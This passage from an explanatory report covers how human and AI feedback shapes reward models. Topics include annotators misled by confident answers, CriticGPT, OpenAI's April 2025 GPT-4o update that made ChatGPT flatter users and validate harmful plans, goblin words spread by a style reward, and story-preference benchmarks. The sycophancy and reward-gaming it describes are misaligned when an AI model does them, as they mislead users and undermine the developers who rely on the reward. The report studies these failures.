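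Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so their results don't show how quickly the effect shrinks when evaluators have more time. It is also unclear how the effect would change with larger models, which would get more answers right but could also make their wrong answers more persuasive. The evaluators were competent but not experts. Specialists like the mathematicians who graded DeepSeek's proofs would presumably be harder to fool, but each label would cost much more.

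### Confident wording

Tone alone can hide mistakes from annotators, without any training against their judgements. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told language models to write cautiously or authoritatively and had crowdworkers mark factual errors in the results. The crowdworkers did not see these instructions and could look facts up online. The researchers then checked a sample more carefully themselves:

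| Instruction to the model | Marked as factually wrong by crowdworkers | Marked as factually wrong by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained at least as many errors as those written without an instruction, but crowdworkers marked half as many in them. The researchers checked only 300 outputs across these and two other instructions, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be noise. The gap between the two groups of judges is much larger. Cautious answers contained fewer errors, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

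Separate annotators rated overall quality, and their ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Good answers may sound more assertive, so this doesn't prove that tone caused the higher ratings. A reward model trained on such ratings can still learn to favour confident answers, as it can learn to favour long ones. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary signs of this in Llama 2, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data and sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality.

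### Critics that help the annotator

An obvious remedy is to make checking easier. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and an answer and lists the answer's faults. Human preferences may also be unreliable for training a critic, since annotators who can't find a bug can't easily tell whether a critique has found it. To avoid this, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, had contractors plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The same contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, already knowing what a good critique should find. OpenAI used those rankings to train the critic with RLHF. Critics that learned only from unaltered code did much worse.

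CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example, five times as long as the student programmers had. The contractors wrote shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know a particular software library. People wrote more comprehensive reviews when they started from CriticGPT's draft than when they worked alone. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), other trainers preferred these reviews to unassisted ones more than 60% of the time.

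The critic also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. People working with it removed some of these, so the teams made fewer false complaints than the critic alone but more than unassisted reviewers. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about invented bugs.

Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also invented more. To control this, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

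reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

Raising λ favours longer critiques. The best setting for producing training labels is unknown, because finding it would mean collecting labels and training a new policy at every setting. McAleese and colleagues did not do this for any setting, so they assume that catching more bugs leads to a better policy. They mention that it might not, because a critic can introduce its own consistent biases into the labels.

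They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one annotator had rated "flawless", mostly on subjects other than code. When it flagged a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they said it had found a problem that substantially lowered their rating. Without critiques, a second annotator gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is uneven because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged. False critiques may also have persuaded some reviewers. Still, the result suggests that ordinary annotation misses a fair number of serious faults.

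### Showing evidence or giving a verdict

A persuasive critique can mislead an annotator just as a persuasive answer can. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini models, each known to be accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker that could search the web was right about 87.7% of them, compared with 75.1% for an average human rater. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right about only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of human raters.

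Leaving those 280 sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of helping the raters. Only showing them the search results and selected quotations, without the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict, clearly improved on working alone. With this help, raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, and did not fall on those it had misjudged. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy on the first group to about 85% but made raters significantly worse on the second, so the net gain disappeared. The combined system reached 91.3% when it used majority votes from raters who saw only the evidence.

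Showing several judges the same critique may also make them agree more than they otherwise would. In a trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI-written critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to establish much, but if a critic does lead annotators to the same mistake, a majority vote will no longer remove it.

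The benefit of showing evidence did not last in the DeepMind study. In a later round with the same pool of raters, who had more practice, unassisted accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a measurable difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than they were unassisted.

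## ChatGPT: flattery in GPT-4o and goblins in GPT-5

Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators more for correct verdicts. A ChatGPT user who rates an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down has no such incentive to check it, and the answer may concern the user's own plans or quarrels. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on these ratings when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered people. A year later, OpenAI traced frequent mentions of goblins in its GPT-5 models' answers to a reward for a playful style.

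### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT then praised almost any idea, however impractical or harmful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that ChatGPT also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

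OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards, which measure things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI believes that the changes in this update together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting flattery. It doesn't say what that signal measured or how much weight users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings received, but an invented example shows how the weakening could work.

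Suppose a user plans to leave a steady job to sell candles and asks what ChatGPT thinks. The policy writes a candid answer and a flattering one, and the total reward is a weighted average of the primary reward and the thumbs reward:

| | Primary reward | Thumbs reward | Total with 30% weight on thumbs | Total with 40% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
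| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The primary reward still scores the candid answer higher by the same margin, but once thumbs ratings make up more than about 36% of the total reward, the flattering answer scores higher overall and training makes it more probable.

The thumbs reward may not have been enough to cause the flattery on its own. The same update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI had judged each change beneficial individually, but its early assessment was that they may together have made the model more flattering. In the example, a 30% weight on thumbs leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.07, but another change that lowered its score by 0.1 would put the flattering answer ahead. OpenAI gives no results for a model trained without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from it.

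Thumbs are still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But they carry less information than a preference pair, because the user rates one answer and never sees the more candid reply the model could have written. The user also rates the answer immediately, before acting on the advice. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

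### Why the tests missed the flattery

Before a release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, although the company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

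OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how much they used the product. These users seemed to like the model. However, thumbs ratings were now part of both the reward and the test, which is the same weakness as using one group of annotators for both training and final grading. The side-by-side choices were a somewhat different measure, but they also recorded what users liked at the time.

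The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag flattery. OpenAI had to weigh these vague concerns against good test scores and approval from users. It chose to release the update, a decision it now calls wrong.

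After the rollback, the company said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour or personality problems, even when the A/B results look good. In some cases, it would offer a new model to volunteers first. It planned to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, but did not say in either account whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings stayed in the reward.

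### How strongly preferences favour agreement

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy and had linked it to human preferences before the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied 15,000 preference pairs from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and fitted a model to predict the preferred answer from these features. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

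The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2, trained partly on this data, did worse on persuasive errors. Sharma and colleagues gave it prompts in which the user stated a misconception. It preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the misconception to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually preferred the correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the answer that agreed with the user 45% of the time.

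Reinforcement learning against this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy but not others. The model was already sycophantic when this training began, so human preferences were only part of the cause.

Agreeing with a user is only a fault when the user is wrong or needs to hear a reservation, and the 2023 analysis of preference pairs did not separate out these cases. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) used a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In the Anthropic dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of this preference for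 agreement came from cases where the user was right.

The averages don't show how much the datasets differed when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. In those cases, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in the Anthropic data, while people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, because its voters judge answers to their own prompts. This suggests that who gives the feedback matters a good deal, though the datasets also differ in prompts and instructions.

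Replacing people with an LLM judge doesn't necessarily remove sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model with GRPO against rubrics for 20 such values, and separately against rubrics for their opposites. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposites. The gap had been 0.3 points at step 10 and was still growing. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to reward agreement, and with 20 random values the effect went in both directions. A developer who writes "be supportive" into a rubric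 could reward sycophancy without noticing, but the experiment doesn't measure how often that happens.

### What flattering answers do to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version treated the user's actions as justified and the other as unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the approving version were afterwards about one point more convinced that they were right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Two further experiments with imagined conflicts gave similar results. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received the disapproving response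 apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the others.

A thumbs reward would have favoured the version that made people less willing to apologise. But the experiment had no neutral chatbot, so the ratings do not show that people want more flattery than an ordinary chatbot gives them. The disapproving version had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and people may have marked it down for being harsh.

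Two later studies included an ordinary chatbot, and neither found that people wanted more flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, one with its default behaviour and three with different instructions. About 400 people each used one version to discuss policy questions or get comments on an email. In a separate test, simulated users pressed the versions with wrong answers. The version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the most flattering 8.7%. But the human participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and they rated the flattering versions no higher than the default. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly.

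*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people liked a chatbot less when it was made more flattering. The study asked 1,500 people to make decisions about matters such as investments and charitable giving. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Talking to it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because it also told them things they hadn't considered. Of 249 researchers surveyed for the paper, 82% had predicted the opposite effect. A more flattering version moderated people's views less, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable.

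These studies suggest that people dislike a chatbot that is blunter than usual but gain little from one that flatters more than usual. A reward based on their ratings would make it hard to train a more candid model, but would not push an ordinary one much further towards flattery. GPT-4o does not fit this pattern well, since the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Perhaps a click on a single answer rewards flattery that people later tire of, but none of these experiments followed people long enough to find out.

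Some users also fail to notice sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, and mostly did not recognise how the two differed. One participant noticed that the first "just validated my ideas" while the other warned of mistakes, but thought their own prompts might have caused the difference. Users who blame their own prompts for sycophancy are unlikely to give the chatbot a thumbs-down for it.

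### How newer models compare

Between March and August 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

In results from 2026, sycophancy varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models about 3,300 messages written to invite undeserved agreement. The models agreed between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time, so at least one developer had almost eliminated the behaviour on this test. The newest models tested were Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 models on the opening messages from their experiment and found no clear trend in sycophancy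 over time.

Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of seven points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. This somewhat supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory had contributed to the flattery in some cases, although the profiles were synthetic and real memories are messier.

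### Goblins in the GPT-5 models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes ChatGPT's growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin", a fault that was mostly harmless but much easier to count than flattery. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not find the cause until after GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became much more common.

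ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and most mentions of "goblin" came from the "Nerdy" one. Its system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of those mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins, on average, about 78 times as often as other responses.

The prompt explained part of this. To find the rest of the cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI does not report how much higher the scores were. Outputs with these words were probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have favored the general style rather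 than the words themselves.

OpenAI also doesn't say how it built this reward. It could have come from human comparisons, an LLM judge given a description of the style, or something else. So the case doesn't show that annotators preferred responses with goblins in them, though it is good evidence about how a rewarded style spreads.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. During training, it tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins with and without that prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If mentions tripled with the prompt, they nearly tripled without it, from a lower starting point. This can happen because the model uses the same weights whatever its system prompt says, so an update that makes "goblin" more probable after one prompt can also make it more probable after others.

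Goblins also spread through the training data. Developers often take outputs from one model and train the next to imitate them, as DeepSeek did with R1. If the reward for playfulness has made goblins more common in those outputs, the next model learns them as part of ordinary good writing and produces more of them from the start. Developers can then use its outputs to train the model after it.

A KL penalty would not necessarily stop this. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, a mention raises the reward by 0.05, and β is also 0.05. By the formula for the best policy, a round of training multiplies the odds of a mention by e, or about 2.7. If the developer then fine-tunes a new model on the results and starts the next round from it, the penalty applies only to drift from that new model. After three rounds, about 20 answers in 1,000 mention goblins, but the penalty in each round covers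 only that round's 2.7-fold increase. OpenAI doesn't say whether its training used such a penalty. The example only shows how a small bias can build up when each model learns from the last.

Preference data can carry the habit as well. When both answers in a pair mention a goblin, the annotator's choice can't count against it.

OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in the data that GPT-5.5 had learned to imitate, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did with that personality turned off. This is consistent with habits spreading through the data, but OpenAI does not report training the same model with and without those examples, so we don't know how much each of the two routes contributed.

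OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI gave it a written instruction instead. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the model's prompt in Codex twice banned talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

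### Approval and style as rewards

The two rewards failed in different ways. The thumbs reward measured users' approval, which OpenAI did want, but at a moment when flattery and good advice can look alike. Better data on what users thought a month later might have corrected it. The Nerdy reward was supposed to measure a style, and more data on user satisfaction would not have revealed that it gave higher scores to answers containing one word, unless that word annoyed people. OpenAI says a single goblin could be charming, and a judge who sees one answer at a time cannot know that thousands of others contain the same joke. Judges have the same difficulty with the words that models repeat when developers train them on stories.

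OpenAI could undo most of the damage from the GPT-4o update by restoring the previous version, but retiring the Nerdy personality only made goblins less frequent in GPT-5.4's responses. It had no effect on GPT-5.5, which had already been trained on the affected data.

The scores OpenAI tracked revealed neither fault. The flattering model did well in offline and A/B tests, and the goblins caused no drop in an evaluation or spike in a training metric. People who read the answers noticed both faults. Their impression of GPT-4o was too vague to outweigh the test results, but for GPT-5.1 a researcher named two words that OpenAI could count, "goblin" and "gremlin". Counting those words would still have missed the model's mentions of pigeons.

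## Short stories: can a reward model predict which one readers prefer?

Before developers use a reward model to train a story-writing model, they can test how often it scores the preferred story higher in pairs with known preferences. The result means little unless we know whose preferences were used. These range from votes on a large Reddit forum to the judgments of four trained annotators.

### Reddit votes as labels

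*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) took its labels from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum with 18.9 million subscribers where people post story ideas and others write the stories. Readers upvote the stories they like, so the forum supplies preference labels at almost no cost. But upvotes are an imperfect way to compare two stories, because a reader may upvote one without opening the other, and a story posted early has longer to collect votes.

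Fein and colleagues filtered the data to reduce these problems. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%. Of the remaining pairs, they kept only those in which the story with more votes had appeared later. For example, if one story appeared an hour after the prompt and got 400 votes, and another appeared four hours after the prompt and got 50, they would drop the pair, because the second story may have got fewer votes due to its late start. They would keep the pair if the second story got 600 votes, since it would have won despite starting late.

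In the pairs that remained, the longer story had won 65.25% of the time. To avoid the usual bias towards length, the researchers grouped pairs by difference in length and removed some until the longer story won half the time. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards. The test stories average 550 words.

Filtering seems to have helped despite the lost data. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at about 65% accuracy. When trained on 1.03 million pairs with the timing rule but without length balancing, it reached about 70% and usually picked the longer story. Training on the far smaller filtered set gave better results than either, though part of that advantage may exist because the test pairs went through the same filters.

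### Prompted judges and trained reward models

The best prompted judge agreed with the votes less often than small models trained on them:

| Model | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| Best generative reward model, trained to reason first | 72% |
| Best generative reward model, trained to give only a verdict | 78% |
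| Best Bradley-Terry reward model (8 billion weights) | 78% |

Fein and colleagues gave the judges a fair chance to predict Reddit users' preferences. They tried several prompts for each family of models, including some that asked which story would get more upvotes, and kept the one that worked best on training data.

The trained models did worse when they wrote out reasons before the verdict. They had learned to reason from explanations by GPT-4.1, which itself agreed with the votes only 70% of the time, so they may have picked up some of its preferences too. The result is therefore better evidence about reasoning learned from another model than about reasoning in general.

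The 78% figure is hard to judge because Fein and colleagues don't report how often a single reader who has read both stories picks the one with more votes. InstructGPT's reward model, by contrast, could be compared with annotators, who agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

The researchers read 50 of the pairs themselves. Winning stories often had a twist or a good joke, such as one about a tyrant queen who wins over her opponents with absurd politeness. Losing stories tended to be dry or confusing but were seldom ungrammatical. These preferences come from one forum, on a site whose users skew male, educated and middle-aged.

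To test the Bradley-Terry model on other stories, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. They showed crowdworkers the stories that the model scored highest and lowest. The crowdworkers chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these pairs, so the reward model had learned something from the votes that applies to other stories. Still, 57% is a modest result, because a good predictor should do best on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 stories.

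### One story in four

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *STORYALIGN*, tested reward models on longer stories, of about 3,000 words on average. Their benchmark, StoryRMB, has 1,133 cases, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time. They also trained two specialised reward models, both called StoryReward. A selection of the results:

| Model | Type | Accuracy |
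|---|---|---|
| StoryReward-Qwen | specialised reward model | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | prompted judge | 66.3% |
| Grok-3 | prompted judge | 62.4% |
| StoryReward-Llama | specialised reward model | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | prompted judge | 56.8% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | general reward model | 49.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | general reward model | 32.7% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | general reward model | 21.3% |
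| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | general reward model | 14.9% |

With over a thousand cases, 14.9% is much too low to be bad luck. The likely cause is the make-up of the benchmark. In 509 cases, a person wrote the preferred story and language models wrote the other three. In the remaining 624, models wrote all four. A reward model that never chose the human story and guessed at random in the rest would score about 14%. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models were indeed much less accurate on the cases with a human story.

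A program that could recognise human writing but could not judge quality would get all 509 of those cases right and a quarter of the rest. Its total would be 59%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

### Who labelled StoryRMB

Xia and colleagues labeled the cases in three ways. In cases where every story was machine-written, four language models scored each story. In 394 of these cases the models' rankings agreed closely, so the researchers averaged the scores and asked annotators, who were students of English, to confirm the resulting ranking. If an annotator couldn't decide, the models' ranking stood. In the other 230 cases the models disagreed strongly, and people ranked the stories from scratch. In the 509 cases with a human-written story, the researchers presumed that this story was the best and asked annotators only to verify this.

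People ranked the stories without a suggested answer in only a fifth of StoryRMB. In the rest, they checked a suggested ranking, which saved about 30% of the time but can sway the person checking it. This weakens the claim that the benchmark records human preferences, though more for some cases than for others.

The all-machine labels are more reliable than their origin suggests. In an appendix, Xia and colleagues test another way of scoring stories with a language model, and this method picks the labelled story in 94% of all-machine cases. Even if it was right in all 394 voted cases, it must also have matched people's own choice in more than 80% of the other 230. The students and the language models apparently chose much the same machine-written stories.

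On cases with a human story, the same method was right only 54% of the time. Its overall accuracy, weighted by the number of cases, is about 76%, a point above StoryReward-Qwen's. The claim that the specialised model outperforms every existing judge is therefore doubtful.

The labels for those cases are also the most doubtful. Xia and colleagues started with 600, dropped 91 because annotators were unsure, and kept 509. These counts include no case in which an annotator thought the machine's story was better. Perhaps none was, but other readers have often preferred machine-written prose to that of trained writers. The annotators were asked to check whether the human story was "indeed the best", which is a leading question.

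### Building pairs without annotators

StoryReward's training data comprises nearly 100,000 pairs, far too many for people to label. Xia and colleagues built about half of them from human stories, using three methods that each rest on an assumption:

- For about 6,000 pairs, they took two similar stories from Douban, a Chinese website, and had GPT-4o invent a premise that could have led to both. The story with more readers counted as better. This assumes that popularity reflects quality, as LitBench does, but without LitBench's correction for timing.
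- For about 30,000 pairs, a language model rewrote part of a human story, such as its ending, and the original counted as better. This assumes that rewriting does harm.
- For about 10,000 pairs, one language model saw a human version of the story and another did not. The first model's story counted as better, on the assumption that human guidance helps.

The researchers checked the second and third assumptions on only 20 samples each. The second assumption looks doubtful for some of the published prompts. One asks for a more poetic and rhythmical version of a plain passage, and another asks for more of the characters' inner conflicts. If the language model did what the prompt asked well, the label is wrong. For most of the other half of the data, either a language model chose the better of two machine-written stories, or a larger model's story counted as better than a smaller model's.

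Xia and colleagues replaced each type of pair in turn with more of these machine comparisons. Accuracy fell from 75.0% to 69.9% without the rewritten stories, to 72.8% without the guided ones, and to 73.9% without the Douban pairs. Replacing the Douban pairs, which reflect real readers' choices, made the least difference, but they were also the smallest group.

Before using guided pairs, the researchers tried the simpler approach of treating the human continuation itself as the better story. The resulting model scored below 30%. They suspect it learned superficial differences between human and machine prose. But a model that had only learned to recognise human writing should have scored about 59%, so whatever this one learned did not carry over to the benchmark.

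A separate test avoids most of the doubts about labels. A Llama model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked each set of 16. Each reward model then picked one story per set. In head-to-head comparisons, StoryReward's pick ranked below another reward model's in fewer than 30% of cases. However, StoryReward may have its own bias toward certain sentence lengths. StoryReward-Qwen tended to pick stories with more very short and very long sentences than the benchmark's preferred stories had, and a policy could easily learn to write such sentences.

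### Texts without obvious mistakes

A reward model can do well on ordinary preference tests by spotting errors. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this. They collected texts from 20 language models in eight genres, including fiction, poetry and advertising, and removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual errors or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, mainly for creativity and style. A pair entered the benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point. The benchmark has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

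Ying and colleagues compared scalar reward models, which output only a number, with generative ones:

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
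| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The paper's headline compares an average of 52.7% for scalar models with 81.8% for generative ones, but the second figure is one model's score in one language. The three generative models average 67% in English, and the best scalar model does as well as the second-best generative one. AceMath judges poems poorly, as expected of a reward model for mathematics. Its English results are also identical to Skywork-Gemma's in seven of the eight genres, probably because of a copying error.

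Fein and colleagues' comparison was better controlled because they trained both kinds of model on the same pairs. They found no advantage for written reasoning. Ying and colleagues also tested 14 prompted judges, which averaged 53.9%, and those that reasoned at length did no better than the others. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B did well on this benchmark, but we can't tell from its score whether writing an assessment was the reason.

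Ying and colleagues describe the benchmark's pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at about 960 and 790. The large differences between genres also call for caution. Accuracy on Chinese poetry ranges from 18.2% to 90%, but nearly all the scores are multiples of one eleventh, so the category probably contains only 11 pairs.

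Only four annotators judged the English texts. Their eight hours of training included discussing their disagreements, so their standards may be more similar than those of four ordinary readers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses their choices on 263 of the benchmark's pairs to test LLM judges.

### Trained writers and general readers

Other projects have used labels from professionals. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) had screenwriters compare stories, and its reward model agreed with their choices 68% of the time. Whether a developer should prefer such labels to Reddit's depends on whether screenwriters and Reddit users want the same things from a story.

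Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, found that they often don't. They asked 28 writers, nearly all with or studying for a master's degree in creative writing, to imitate well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of human and machine excerpts without knowing which were which. No writer judged their own excerpts.

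In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The shares below follow from the paper's odds ratios and predicted probabilities for writing quality. Kappa measures agreement within each group, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement:

| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the prompted model's excerpt | 27% | 57% |
| Agreement (kappa) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
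| Chose the fine-tuned model's excerpt | 58% | 70% |
| Agreement (kappa) | 0.67 | 0.12 |

If judges chose each of two options equally often, a kappa of 0.41 would mean that two judges agree about 70% of the time, and a kappa of 0.08 would mean 54% agreement. A reward model trained on the general readers' choices would therefore learn very little from any single label. These readers' overall leaning towards the machine's stories only becomes visible across thousands of judgements.

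In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) looked at the reasons the 28 writers and an earlier group of 131 general readers gave for their preferences. General readers often praised writing that flowed or was easy to follow. The writers discussed the narrator's voice, imagery and how the sentences worked. One excerpt used internet slang to describe a character called Kant. A writer thought the slang made him believable as a millennial who spends his life online, while a general reader had to reread the passage and preferred the simpler version. Another general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences.

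After fine-tuning, the writers also leaned towards the machine's excerpts, so loyalty to human authors can't fully explain their earlier preference. They seem to have objected mainly to the style of prompted models, including its clichés. Fine-tuning removed much of that style, and an AI detector caught 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The models date from 2024, so the shares may well be different for current models. The difference in what the two groups look for is likely to last longer.

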